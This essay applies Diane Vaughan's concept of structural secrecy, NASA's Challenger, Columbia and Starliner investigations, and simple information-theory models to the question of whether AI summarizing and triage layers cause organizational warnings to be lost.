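# Structural secrecy when AI systems summarize and filter organizational information

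## What structural secrecy means and where AI enters the flow of reports

In the sociology of organizations, structural secrecy means that an organization's ordinary structure keeps the people who could act on a problem from grasping how serious it is, even though nobody is trying to hide anything. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of NASA, which kept flying its space shuttle with a known flaw until *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, enlarged edition 2015) devotes a chapter to structural secrecy and treats the disaster as a mistake rather than misconduct.

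Organizations now send a good deal of their internal information through AI systems that summarize documents, sort incoming cases and write reports. Vaughan saw warnings weaken when people did these same jobs. AI could make the losses worse, or it could pass upward some of what people leave out. Telling which is happening requires a fairly exact way to distinguish structural secrecy from what merely resembles it.

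### Vaughan's definition

*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) defines structural secrecy as the way "the structure of organizations and their regulatory relations impedes knowledge and understanding" of what goes on in the workplace. Because the definition includes regulatory relations, it applies beyond bosses and subordinates. An outside inspector who learns about a factory mainly from its engineers depends on them much as the factory's chief executive does.

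The definition covers understanding as well as knowledge. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, points out that everyone involved knew about the recurring damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but they judged the risk differently from later critics. Structure affected the flow of information, which is a chronic problem everywhere, and also how people interpreted the information they received. A report can therefore mention a fault clearly and accurately without its reader realizing that the fault could kill someone.

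In a hypothetical example, a housing company runs forty apartment buildings. In one of them, an old gas boiler has started pushing exhaust fumes back into the basement on some days.

The first cause of structural secrecy is division of labor. In an apartment building, for example, the front desk logs two tenants' complaints of headaches. A heating technician notices soot near the flue. The purchasing office sees that the carbon monoxide alarms have been replaced twice in a year and blames a bad batch. Each office handles its own item properly. Anyone who saw all three facts together would shut off the boiler, but it is nobody's job to combine them. Vaughan argues more generally that as organizations grow, most of what happens in one part becomes invisible from the others, and that physical distance makes this worse.

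Managers at each level then shorten whatever does get written down. The technician fills a page, doubts included. The building manager turns the page into a paragraph, and the area manager turns the paragraph into a line in a table: "Boiler serviced, monitoring." The director reads forty such lines. Each of them has acted reasonably, since a director cannot read forty technicians' pages every week. At NASA, the lowest level of review involved thick packages of charts and day-long arguments. By the top level, these had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data was gone. Demanding more reports does not reliably help. Vaughan observes that rules for distributing information widely can leave people with piles of paper they never read, and that executive summaries, though useful, "condense and omit information, selectively concealing and revealing."

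Specialized language may prevent even a reader who gets the full page from judging it. The technician has written "intermittent spillage at the draught diverter." In the heating trade, spillage means that combustion gas is escaping into the room, but the director, a lawyer by training, takes it to mean spilled water.

Outsiders misread NASA's vocabulary in this way. Vaughan found that a "waiver" at the agency was a signed document showing that engineers had done an extra review and justified an exception to a rule. Members of the presidential commission on the accident took the word as a verb and concluded that managers had ignored the rule. They also read an engineer's memo about "catastrophe" as an urgent warning, but the word was an official category that applied to more than 700 shuttle parts. It had lost its emotional force for insiders through constant bureaucratic use. When insiders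 wanted to convey real worry, they spoke of having "a bad day," a phrase that no outsider would have thought to look for when searching the files for signs of danger.

### Signals that do not look like warnings

Structure does more harm because danger is not always obvious. In *Changing NASA*, Vaughan (2006) describes three patterns of information that made a growing hazard look like normal operation to competent people at the time.

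A mixed signal is a bad result followed by good ones. For example, the boiler leaks fumes on Monday, the technician adjusts it, and after four clean tests he concludes that he has found and fixed the cause. A weak signal is an incident outside the accepted limits whose circumstances were so unusual that nobody expects them again, such as fumes that came back only during a storm from an odd direction. A routine signal recurs so often that people come to see it as normal, as when the alarm chirps every winter. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan adds missing signals, which never reach the overseers. NASA's outside safety regulators visited infrequently and generally heard about a problem only if the engineers had already classed it as serious.

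The term "weak signal" has a longer history in business strategy, where its meaning is looser. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (2026) traces it to the strategist Igor Ansoff, who used it in 1975 to mean early, incomplete and ambiguous indications of future change, whether or not the change is dangerous. For the study of safety reporting, it makes sense to combine Ansoff's ambiguity with Vaughan's concern with hazards, and to define a weak signal as a sign of danger so ambiguous, rare or unprecedented that it does not look alarming when it occurs.

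These patterns matter for reporting because people pass on their interpretation of a signal more often than the signal itself. Once the technician has decided that unusual weather caused the fumes, he reports "weather-related, resolved," and the director cannot see how shaky that conclusion was. The organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption. Any person or program that later shortens the technician's note starts from a version he has already made less alarming.

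### Neighboring ideas

Costas and Grey's *Secrecy at Work* follows the philosopher Sissela Bok in counting concealment as secrecy only if it is intentional, so forgetting to mention something does not qualify. By that definition, what Vaughan calls structural secrecy is not secrecy. After *Challenger*, the accepted story was that managers had hidden the booster problem from their superiors, which she calls individual secrecy. She found from the records that they had broken no rules, and she chose the phrase "structural secrecy" partly to mark the contrast. If the housing company's area manager deletes the boiler from the table to protect his bonus, that is concealment in Costas and Grey's sense, and the remedy is to discipline or replace him. Replacing him will not help if he shortens the entry because the table has one line per building.

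*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) reviews research on organizational silence, in which employees keep problems to themselves because speaking up seems risky or futile. Structural secrecy can occur even among people who speak freely, but the two are hard to separate in practice. In *Changing NASA*, Vaughan counts as structural secrecy the case of people who had relevant information but did not feel empowered to raise it because of their location, expertise or rank. AI may affect silence too. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* warns that people may become less willing to tell the truth about failures once their accounts become durable, attributable, machine-readable records. That would be a real harm, but it is different from an AI summary leaving out a warning that someone wrote down.

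Vaughan's better-known concept is the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually redefine an anomaly as acceptable because earlier ones did no visible harm. In Vaughan's explanation, normalization happened in the group that handled the boosters, and structural secrecy explains why nobody outside the group stepped in. Popular accounts tend to conflate the two. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, for instance, lists poor communication among the ingredients of normalization. The technician who stops worrying about fumes has normalized them, while structural secrecy keeps the director from learning that there was anything to worry about. The distinction matters for AI because a program that accurately repeats the technician's word "acceptable" passes on that error. A better program would not have saved the tenants unless it also had information about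 the soot, the headaches and the alarms.

Far more of the literature is about the opacity of AI systems themselves. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) separates technical opacity, where an algorithm's workings are hard to understand, from intentional secrecy, where its owners prefer not to disclose them and may overstate the risks of disclosure to avoid being held to account. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a similar distinction, citing Frank Pasquale's work on financial and search algorithms whose operators chose to conceal them. Both kinds of opacity hide the algorithm, whereas structural secrecy hides the state of the boiler. A rule that shows the director only messages containing the word "urgent" is easy to understand but could block the technician's note completely, while a model whose internal workings nobody can explain might pass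 it on intact.

### Three places where AI joins the chain

Most of these systems run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. This training lets them summarize, classify or draft text on request. *Organizing Intelligence* (Gonzalez, 2026), a primer from Google DeepMind, contrasts simple assistants, which need a person at every input and output, with agents, which take a goal, plan the steps, carry them out and coordinate with other agents. Someone who asks an assistant to summarize a document usually still has the original, but after an agent has worked for a day, the person who assigned the work may see only the agent's account of what it did.

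An AI layer is any step between a source and a decision-maker at which an AI system summarizes, sorts or writes up information. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes similar uses in firms and states, where AI systems now retrieve and rank documents, compress evidence into summaries, and draft memos and recommendations.

A summarizing layer shortens existing material. The housing company's director might ask for the week's forty inspection reports in ten bullet points. *Mind the Intent Gap* (2026), which is about software teams, describes a case in which one person has an AI expand a three-line request into a forty-page document and the next person has another AI cut it to five bullets. No one reads the forty pages, and the original intention is lost along the way. Designers can let readers trace a summary back to its evidence. *Relic* (2026) describes an AI "secretary" that reports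 on the work of many agents to a human, who can ask for the evidence and review history behind any summary. This is better than having no access to the evidence, but it helps only a reader who already has some reason to ask, and a summary such as "Boiler serviced, monitoring" gives the director no reason to.

A triage layer leaves messages unchanged and decides their order. The software marks some tenants' emails as urgent and others as routine, and the note about headaches lands on page six of the queue. Niu compares this to the Tang court in China, where eunuchs who began as messengers gained the power to put some memorials before others. This let them decide which problems the emperor treated as urgent, and they did not always need to falsify anything to do it. Cruder filters than today's have done similar harm. The commission that investigated *Challenger* had three months to finish and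 searched its computerized archive by keyword and name. Vaughan argues that this separated statements from the context that gave them their meaning.

A report-writing layer produces the first account that anyone else will read. The technician talks into his phone, or just closes a ticket, and the system writes the entry. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Smoothing*, studied AI-written project status reports at a software firm. The reports contained fewer cues of distress about blocked tasks, so the blockages seemed less urgent. Colleagues collaborated less on them, and the teams resolved fewer. Team members also spoke to one another less, which made the help they did give less effective. This study is the closest thing to a direct observation of the effect, but it covers only one company and concerns help among colleagues, whereas Vaughan's account concerns what people higher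 up or outside could see.

### When a lost warning counts

No study seems to have tested Vaughan's concept on AI layers. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) make the most serious use of her work in connection with AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, they argue that the companies building frontier AI are drifting toward failure as NASA did, and they list structural secrecy among four mechanisms behind the drift. Safety teams, product teams and leadership work in separate settings with different incentives, so safety researchers' concerns may never influence a decision to release a model. The argument is plausible, but it describes people failing to inform other people, not AI systems filtering what people report. Barkett and colleagues also concede that their evidence, such as the public resignations of safety researchers, fits equally well with organizations that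 are learning under difficult conditions.

Niu's hypothesis is closer in content because it puts AI between the decision-maker and the record, but it is based on theories of delegation and control and does not draw on Vaughan. Niu's statistical analysis compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds that governments with more capacity and more digital administration have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Niu reads this as consistent with failures being absorbed internally, but the pattern would look much the same if well-run states had fewer failures. The measure also concerns what the public sees, which is very different from what a director sees.

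The idea that AI layers create structural secrecy therefore has to be tested with accuracy tests of summaries, medical trials and surveys of office workers, all of which researchers conducted for other purposes. To avoid reading too much into this evidence, one needs a definition of a clear case. A lost warning is a case of AI structural secrecy if it meets five conditions.

1. The warning was in the source record, meaning the original documents, data or observations. If the technician never noted the soot, no later step can have lost it.
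2. An AI layer dropped the warning or softened it. A summary that turns "may be leaking exhaust gas" into "minor flue wear" qualifies even though it mentions the flue.
3. This happened in ordinary operation. Nobody had told the system to leave out bad news, nobody had attacked it, and it had not broken down.
4. The reader could have acted on the warning. The director had the authority to shut off the boiler and would have received the report in time.
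5. The human route would have carried it. Had the building manager written the summary, or the front desk sorted the messages, the warning would have got through.

Some instructions are hard to classify under the third condition. A limit of five bullets is an ordinary instruction, while an order to keep the boiler out of the board papers is concealment. "Keep the tone positive" falls somewhere in between, as many real instructions probably do.

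Few studies can meet all five. Researchers who plant a warning in a document and then check the summary can settle the first two with some confidence, but they learn little about whether a real manager would have acted on the warning. Studies inside working companies include real managers but often lack the source record, so nobody can tell what the summary left out.

The fifth condition, that the warning would have survived without the AI, is the hardest to meet and is easily forgotten. Vaughan found structural secrecy in an organization where people did all the summarizing, so a warning that disappears in an AI summary might have disappeared anyway. In that case the company still has a problem, but the AI did not create it. Comparing AI summaries with human ones can also show that AI helped. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), workers and managers imagined AI stand-ins for managers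 that would carry complaints up from the shop floor with their meaning intact, including complaints that the hierarchy would otherwise have filtered out. These hopes are not evidence that the technology works, but the same comparison could detect such a benefit if a warning that the building manager would have cut reached the director because an AI wrote the summary.

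## Evidence from accident investigations: Challenger, Columbia and Starliner

Accident investigators can obtain material that researchers seldom see, such as e-mails, draft briefings and recordings of meetings. Readers can use it to trace a warning from the engineer who raised it to the manager who could have acted on it, and compare the versions along the way. NASA's accidents have left an unusually full record of such material. None of them involved AI systems that summarized or filtered information, so they serve as the human baseline.

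### How the O-ring problem passed review

The shuttle's solid rocket boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one. Engineers inspected it, calculated a safety margin and concluded that a ring could survive more damage than this. According to Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures*, this first decision to accept damage became the precedent for later ones.

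Before every launch, the engineers' diagnosis went up through the four levels of the Flight Readiness Review. NASA had made the review adversarial and open to all so that weak engineering arguments would fail. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why this did not work for the O-rings. The top administrators and the specialists from other areas depended on the booster project for their information and analysis. Each level received the project's conclusion along with its evidence, and each approval became part of the basis for the next. The review therefore ratified the judgment it was supposed to test, and its four levels provided little more scrutiny than one would have.

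NASA's system for tracking anomalies had a related flaw. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the accident, found that the system flagged only anomalies "outside the data base," meaning outside earlier experience. Under such a rule, each time engineers accept more severe erosion, they widen the range of erosion that the system won't flag. Modern software that looks for departures from past data has the same weakness if that data already contains the early stages of the problem.

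In January 1986, on the eve of *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching because the forecast was for unprecedented cold. Thirty-four people in three places argued about it by teleconference for several hours, and nobody told a safety representative about the call. Managers wanted numbers that the engineers did not have. The engineers were expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, instead of having to prove it safe as usual. The company withdrew its objection, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

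The years before the teleconference reveal more about structural secrecy than the teleconference itself. By 1986 everyone in the review chain had repeatedly approved flights despite O-ring erosion, so anyone raising a new warning had one evening to argue against all those approvals.

### From a foam strike to a three-minute item

*Columbia* was lost in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam came off its external tank during launch, hit the left wing at about 500 miles per hour and made a hole in it. When the shuttle reentered the atmosphere sixteen days later, hot gas got in through the hole and destroyed the wing from inside.

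The loss of information began before *Columbia*'s flight. Two missions earlier, foam from the same part of the tank had struck a booster. At the next readiness review, managers justified flying by restating earlier assessments of foam loss. Nobody mentioned the strike at the review for *Columbia*. During the flight, the head of the Mission Management Team, the group of managers in charge of the mission, looked up the justification from the earlier review and called it "lousy" in an e-mail. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how information is generally "rolled-up," abbreviated and simplified as it rises, until weak signals drop out of memos and presentations altogether.

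Launch cameras had filmed the foam hitting *Columbia* but gave no clear view of the damage, so engineers wanted pictures of the wing from military satellites. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes three requests, made in person to a launch manager, by telephone to the office that integrated the shuttle's systems, and by e-mail to an engineering manager. The Mission Management Team canceled all three, partly because they had not come through the proper channels. The engineers assessing the debris then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that could have shown the damage.

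Other engineers, at NASA's Langley and Johnson centers, wrote e-mails about what the strike might mean for landing. Colleagues shared these and took them seriously, but nobody forwarded them to the Mission Management Team. The board attributed this at least partly to organizational structure, since distance and rank separated the writers from the decision-makers.

The debris team's formal analysis got shorter as it moved up the hierarchy. The team cut its briefing to fit the Mission Evaluation Room's schedule, but it still took 40 minutes. When the subject reached the Mission Management Team, the team discussed it for three minutes.

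Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on the presentation of information, analyzed how a now-famous slide from the longer briefing would affect a reader. Its title stated that test data indicated "conservatism." The word referred to the choice of test models, but it sounded as though the damage estimate erred on the safe side. Below the title were eleven short sentences at six levels of importance. Only the last lines showed that the engineers' test data came from pieces of foam of about 3 cubic inches, while the piece that hit *Columbia* might have measured 1,920, or 640 times as much. Later analysis reduced that ratio to 400. Tufte suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

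Measuring the slide's quality as a summary by checking it for each important fact in the analysis would have missed its flaws, because the slide included the crucial number. The title, the number's position at the bottom, and vague wording made the danger easy to overlook. The slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times, once for an amount of damage that would kill the crew. The board could easily imagine a senior manager reading the slide without realizing that it dealt with a threat to life.

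The analysis behind the slides was also weak, so better slides would not have solved everything. The engineers had used a computer model called Crater far outside its validated range. Boeing had just moved this work from California to Houston. A risk assessment in October 2002 had warned that the move would increase the danger to missions because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. The Houston engineers did not ask the California team for help. In *NASA Cultures*, the historian Alexander Brown argues that the Houston engineers did not know the model's limits because a computer now did calculations that engineers had once done by hand.

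### More hazards than anyone could read

NASA's managers also had far too much to read. The shuttle program's list of critical items covered 5,396 hazards. For 4,222 of them, a failure would mean the loss of the shuttle and its crew. The program had issued waivers, or formal exceptions to its rules, for 3,233 of those. More than 36 percent of these waivers, over 1,100, had gone ten years without review. The program manager, who was responsible for the safety of the whole shuttle, had a safety staff of one.

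In 1986, the Rogers Commission had already found that the critical items list had so many entries that each seemed less serious. NASA shortened the list after *Challenger*, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the number of critical items and waivers had since grown substantially. Adding another human reviewer helps only a little when people cannot read everything they receive, which is the best argument in the NASA record for adding an AI system to the reporting chain.

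Listing every waiver that nobody has opened in ten years would take only an ordinary database query, not AI. Reading the hazard reports is harder. Investigators found that many of them relied on subjective words, such as "believed," or on the argument that earlier flights had gone well. A language model could read all the reports and pick out those that cite past success where they should cite a test. It might also put together the shuttle's total risk, which no office at NASA was responsible for doing. From 2001 the program no longer required Boeing to analyze hazards for the shuttle as a whole, only for its subsystems.

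But such a system would have been working from incomplete records. NASA's main problem-reporting database included a foam strike on the heat shield only if someone had declared it an "in-flight anomaly." Managers treated most foam damage as routine maintenance, so the database didn't show the trend. An AI system that searched it and summarized the results would have made the record look complete. To detect the trend, the system would also have needed the launch films and tile repair records. Someone would have had to decide that those were relevant to safety, and misjudging this was a large part of NASA's error.

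The board thought the shuttle program had enough data to detect the trend, but the data were scattered among several databases. An AI system with access to those databases might have found the trend. Whether a manager would then have acted depends on why the earlier warnings had failed.

### Managers, leaders or structure

The Rogers Commission blamed the Challenger accident mostly on people. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the commission concluded that safety problems had bypassed key managers and that those responsible for the decision would probably have stopped the launch "had they known all the facts." The commission in effect described a failure of communication, and it singled out project managers at NASA's Marshall center, who oversaw the boosters, for keeping problems to themselves.

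The commission's implication that the decision-makers had not "known all the facts" is hard to reconcile with its findings about 1985. NASA Headquarters held a thorough review of the O-ring problem that year, and the commission judged the information presented there detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. If so, communication had not failed at that point. Vaughan's distinction between knowing about the erosion and grasping its danger fits the 1985 review better, since Headquarters received the details along with the project's conclusion that the shuttle could fly. In her view, the phrase "communication failure" draws attention to individual managers and away from the structure that made their superiors depend on them.

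But if structural secrecy covers both information that never arrived and information that arrived and reassured people, as her reply implies, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. One useful test would be to give the same documents to competent engineers with no connection to the project. If they also found the risk acceptable, the problem was the evidence, not the original readers' dependence on the booster group.

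NASA's changes after *Challenger* provide a rough test of the commission's view. The managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other jobs or retired early. NASA let working engineers attend every level of the readiness review instead of only the lower ones, and it began recording anomalies to track trends. Seventeen years later, different managers made much the same mistake. This is strong evidence against blaming a few bad managers, but less clear evidence that structure was the cause, because budget cuts and schedule pressure had also persisted, and any of the three could have caused the *Columbia* accident.

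The sociologist Ron Westrum puts more weight on leaders. He argues that employees learn from their leaders' preferences what kind of news is welcome, and that information flows accordingly. Much of the *Columbia* record fits this. Recordings of the Mission Management Team show its leader hurrying toward the conclusion that the foam posed no danger to the flight, and the board found that every manager knew this "party line" before the analysis was done. Vaughan would answer that other causes shaped the leaders' preferences. The White House and Congress had kept NASA short of money while expecting it to keep to a schedule. The managers repeated a definition of risk that they had inherited, and they worried about delays because they thought safety was settled.

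Both accounts seem right about different periods. NASA had classed foam damage as a maintenance matter since the first shuttle flight in 1981, and Vaughan found no trail of worried memos about it like the one for the O-rings, so leaders apparently had no concerns to suppress. During *Columbia*'s last sixteen days, however, engineers were worried and asked for pictures, and managers refused. An AI layer could perhaps have assembled the history of foam strikes beforehand, but it is much less clear how it could have helped engineers whose managers had already made up their minds.

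The Columbia board's findings are also not independent evidence for Vaughan's theory. Vaughan (2006) recounts in *NASA Revisited* that she testified to the board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report. The e-mails, recordings and slides exist regardless of her theory, but she influenced much of the board's interpretation of them.

Outside NASA, warnings often reached an organization's leaders without preventing disaster. Choo sorts disasters by whether people could not recognize a warning, discounted it, or recognized it but could not respond effectively because of rules and roles. At Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995, internal auditors reported in 1994 that the trader Nick Leeson ran both trading and the back office in Singapore. The investment bank's chief executive and several other senior executives saw the report but had changed nothing by February 1995. Enron's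 directors received substantial information about the transactions that ruined the company, and approved many of them. Better summaries would not have saved either firm. Choo's examples are illustrations and cannot show how common each kind of failure is, but they are a reason not to expect too much from better reporting alone.

### Starliner

NASA's most recent investigation of this kind concerns Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. On its first crewed flight, in June 2024, five thrusters shut down as the capsule approached the station, and the crew temporarily lost full control. They recovered enough thrusters to dock. After months of argument, NASA brought the capsule back without its two astronauts, who came home on a SpaceX vehicle in March 2025. NASA released the investigators' report in February 2026 and classed the flight as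 a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

Some of the Starliner report's findings are close to what Vaughan described. NASA had bought flights as a service and left much of the design to Boeing. According to a passage of the report quoted in Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner*, this arrangement left the agency with too little data to understand whether the spacecraft was fit to fly. One result, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026), was that nobody identified a flaw in the propulsion system until shortly before the crewed launch, although the system had lacked the required backup for leaving orbit since early in its development. The boundary between customer and contractor restricted the flow of information, as distance and rank had at NASA in 2003.

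NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* found that NASA had limited rights to Boeing's flight simulator training data but never exercised them, and so did not fully analyze the simulation failures. An AI system could have reviewed the data quickly, but only after someone at NASA had asked for the data.

Other findings look less like structural secrecy. The report describes selective sharing of data between NASA and Boeing, and the Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance* says staff feared that others were filtering or sanitizing what they saw. If people did this on purpose, it was concealment. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) includes an excerpt describing "organizational silence" among people who believed that the program's leaders had already decided to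 accept the risk. But Joey Roulette of Reuters reported that the investigators also heard about yelling and contentious meetings.

There is some disagreement about why NASA took 21 months to call the flight a serious mishap. Isaacman (2026), in *Message from Jared Isaacman*, a letter from the head of the agency, says that concern for Starliner's reputation influenced the decision not to declare one, although the costs were a hundred times the threshold. The inspector general cites ambiguous reporting requirements. Both could be true, since an ambiguous rule lets people choose the answer that suits them. Only the first explanation involves a motive, but the resulting silence looks the same from the outside.

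The biggest difference from *Columbia* is that the objections eventually had an effect. NASA offices outside the Starliner program felt that its leaders were ignoring them, and it took what the investigators call "governance intervention" to get more data analyzed before the decision on the crew's return. There was time for this because the astronauts were safe on the station. *Columbia*'s engineers had sixteen days and no comparable group willing to intervene. Starliner is mixed evidence for structural secrecy because the contract kept a good deal of information from NASA before launch, but the main problem in orbit was disagreement about a known danger.

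### Hindsight and the missing cases

Investigators work backward from an accident, so they know which signal mattered, while managers at the time did not. By 2003 the shuttle had flown more than a hundred times, and foam had struck it on every mission without causing a disaster. The O-rings and the foam stand out now because they led to fatal accidents. Nobody has examined the thousands of other items on NASA's list as carefully to see how many also involved worried engineers, condensed summaries and neglected e-mails but turned out to be harmless.

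Accident inquiries are a limited guide to designing a filter, because they can show that a system should have flagged the foam that struck Columbia but not how many false alarms it would also have raised. A program that flagged every hazard in the most serious class would have sent managers 4,222 warnings, again leaving them with too many to tell which ones mattered.

Investigators don't hold an inquiry when an organization loses a warning but avoids an accident, and they usually don't when a warning gets through and someone fixes the problem. The Columbia board tried to make up for this by looking at the Navy's nuclear reactor program, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The program reported problems upward by more than one path, insisted on hearing minority opinions, and did not let slides replace formal written reports. These practices are sensible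 and may well explain part of the record. But the board chose the program because of its success, and the Navy's submarine safety effort, the board's other naval example, was relatively immune to the budget pressure that NASA faced. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of good reporting from that of money and independence, or show how often ordinary reporting loses a serious warning. Measuring how often that happens would require sampling the routine files of organizations where nothing went wrong, which accident investigators have no reason to do.

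## Theory: how layers lose warnings, and what changes when a layer is AI

Theory can show which features of a reporting chain cause warnings to be lost, and which of those features change when an AI system takes over a step. It can't provide the missing figure for how often warnings are lost either.

### Conclusions without their evidence

March and Simon described uncertainty absorption in their 1958 book *Organizations*. It occurs when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and then passes on only the conclusion, as Hansen and Borch (2021) summarize it in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*. March and Simon's example is turning questionnaires into statistical tables. If half the respondents had misread a question, anyone who saw only the tables would not learn of it.

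The recipient of such a message can check whether it is consistent with itself and with other messages. Otherwise he has to trust whoever edited it, and March and Simon thought this trust rested mainly on knowing the source and its biases. The director of the housing company may have learned over the years that one area manager plays everything down, so he calls when that manager writes "monitoring". An AI layer's biases are harder to learn through experience but easier to measure, if the company tests for them. The director has no such history with a new AI system, but the company can run the system on a thousand old inspection reports and count the warnings it drops, which would be impractical with an area manager.

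Hansen and Borch interviewed 182 people in finance, 45 of whom used machine learning for trading, investment or risk management. They concluded that the models reduced uncertainty about markets but added uncertainty about how the models reached their predictions. The added uncertainty matters less for summaries. A trader has to wait for the market to move to check a prediction, but a reader who has the original document can compare it with the summary without understanding the model.

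### Precise words for common problems

Some of the loss comes from vocabulary. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, model a firm in which a salesman meets customers and an engineer solves their problems. People can learn only so many words, so the two agree in advance on a code that divides all possible problems into groups, with one word for each group. When the engineer hears a word, he still has to search that group for the actual problem. The best code minimizes the average cost of searching:

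D = Σ pₖ · d(nₖ)

Here pₖ is how often the salesman uses word k, nₖ is the number of problems the word covers, and d(nₖ) is the cost of searching among nₖ problems.

An efficient code therefore has precise words for frequent problems and vague words for rare ones. Suppose a technician has two words for three boiler faults, and finding the fault takes one check for each fault the word covers. Stuck thermostats make up 90 percent of calls, and blocked flues and cracked heat exchangers 5 percent each. The best code has one word for the thermostat and groups the other two as "other boiler fault," which takes an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 checks. Giving the blocked flue its own word and grouping the thermostat with the heat exchanger would raise the average to 1.95.

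The two faults lumped together are the ones that can put carbon monoxide into the building. The formula accounts for how often a fault occurs but not how dangerous it is. A company can correct this by giving a rare hazard its own word, but only if somebody has already thought of that hazard. The model also understates the risk in most offices, because its engineer always searches until he finds the problem, while a director who reads "other boiler fault" may just go on to the next line.

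A code that works well within a unit can cause misunderstandings between units. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing everyone aboard. Crémer and colleagues, drawing on Scott Snook's study of the accident, point out that the Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and Army pilots did not. The fighter pilots therefore expected no American helicopters in the no-fly zone, and the Army pilots did not think the order on aircraft barred them from flying there.

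A firm can make all its units share one language, but that language will fit the average of their problems and describe each unit's own work less precisely. Alternatively, the units can keep their own languages and rely on a manager to translate. In the model, information technology that makes vague messages easier to sort out favors the common language, and firms then need fewer managers. An AI system that makes translation easier should instead give units more reason to keep their own languages and depend on a translating layer, with software doing the translation.

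### The limit on what a summary can carry

Suppose X is the true state of the boiler, Y is the technician's page and Z is the building manager's summary. If the manager knows about the boiler only from the page, the three form a chain, X → Y → Z, and the data processing inequality applies:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The mutual information, I(X;Y), is how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Rewriting the page cannot add to the information it contains about the boiler. For example, if the boiler is equally likely to be safe or dangerous and the technician's verdict is right 90 percent of the time, the verdict carries 0.53 bits of the one bit needed for certainty. If the manager then copies the verdict correctly 90 percent of the time, the summary is right 82 percent of the time and carries 0.32 bits.

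Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to AI agents that pass summaries to one another. They prove that such a team cannot outperform a single ideal reader who has all the original material. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, applies the inequality to AI systems that debate among themselves without going back to the evidence. In Shin's fact-checking experiments, one form of debate kept 88 percent of the original accuracy, but a score for how well the evidence supported the answers fell by 43 percent. This resembles uncertainty absorption, since the conclusions survived better than the reasons for them. Doubts may be particularly easy to lose. In the AI relays of *Lost Before Translation* (2026), hedges disappeared sooner than the facts they qualified.

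The inequality does not apply when a later stage can return to the source record. The director breaks the chain by opening the technician's page, and so does an AI system that writes the director's summary from the technicians' pages instead of the managers' paragraphs. In either case, the director can learn no more than the pages contain without new evidence, such as a carbon monoxide reading from a second technician.

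People often get information from outside the chain without planning to. The building manager may have smelled the fumes himself, or he may ring the technician to ask what "intermittent" means. An AI layer that receives only the manager's paragraph can do neither, so the inequality limits it more than it would limit a person in the same position. An AI system connected to the company's whole archive is limited less than a person would be, so which sources the designers connect to the system may matter more than how well it writes.

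The inequality also concerns what a text contains, which is different from what its reader learns. A director learns more from reading two accurate lines than from a thick file he never opens.

### Scattered evidence and long chains

A company can lose a warning before anyone summarizes it, because each office decides separately whether its own evidence is worth sending on. Suppose ten offices each notice one sign of a dangerous boiler. Each sign has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it is twice as likely in a building with a dangerous boiler as in a safe one. Before anyone looks, the odds that a given building has a dangerous boiler are 1 to 1,000. One sign raises them to 2 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.2 percent, which is far too low to justify alerting the director. But someone who saw all ten signs would multiply the ratios to get 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the odds to 1,024 to 1,000,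 a probability of about 51 percent.

The offices have good reason not to forward every sign. If each sign appears in 90 percent of buildings with dangerous boilers and 45 percent of safe ones, forwarding them all would produce an average of 4.5 messages about each safe building. A program that could read all the offices' records could avoid this by adding up the signs before alerting anyone.

The 51 percent figure assumes that the signs are independent given the state of the boiler, so that one sign makes another no more likely. If a single cold week caused all ten, they would be little stronger evidence than one. The program would also have to account for offices that saw nothing. With the same percentages, eight signs out of ten leave the odds of danger at about 8.5 to 1,000, or less than 1 percent, because the two missing signs are strong evidence against it. A program that used only the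 eight signs would get odds of 256 to 1,000, or 20 percent, and raise many false alarms. This is a practical problem for AI systems that work from written reports, because few people report that a flue looked normal.

Once somebody has sent a warning, its chance of reaching the director depends partly on how many layers it passes through. Suppose four managers in turn each keep a weak warning with probability 0.8. It reaches the director with probability 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. With a single AI layer that reads the source record and keeps the warning with probability 0.6, it reaches the director more often, even though the AI drops such warnings twice as often as any one manager.

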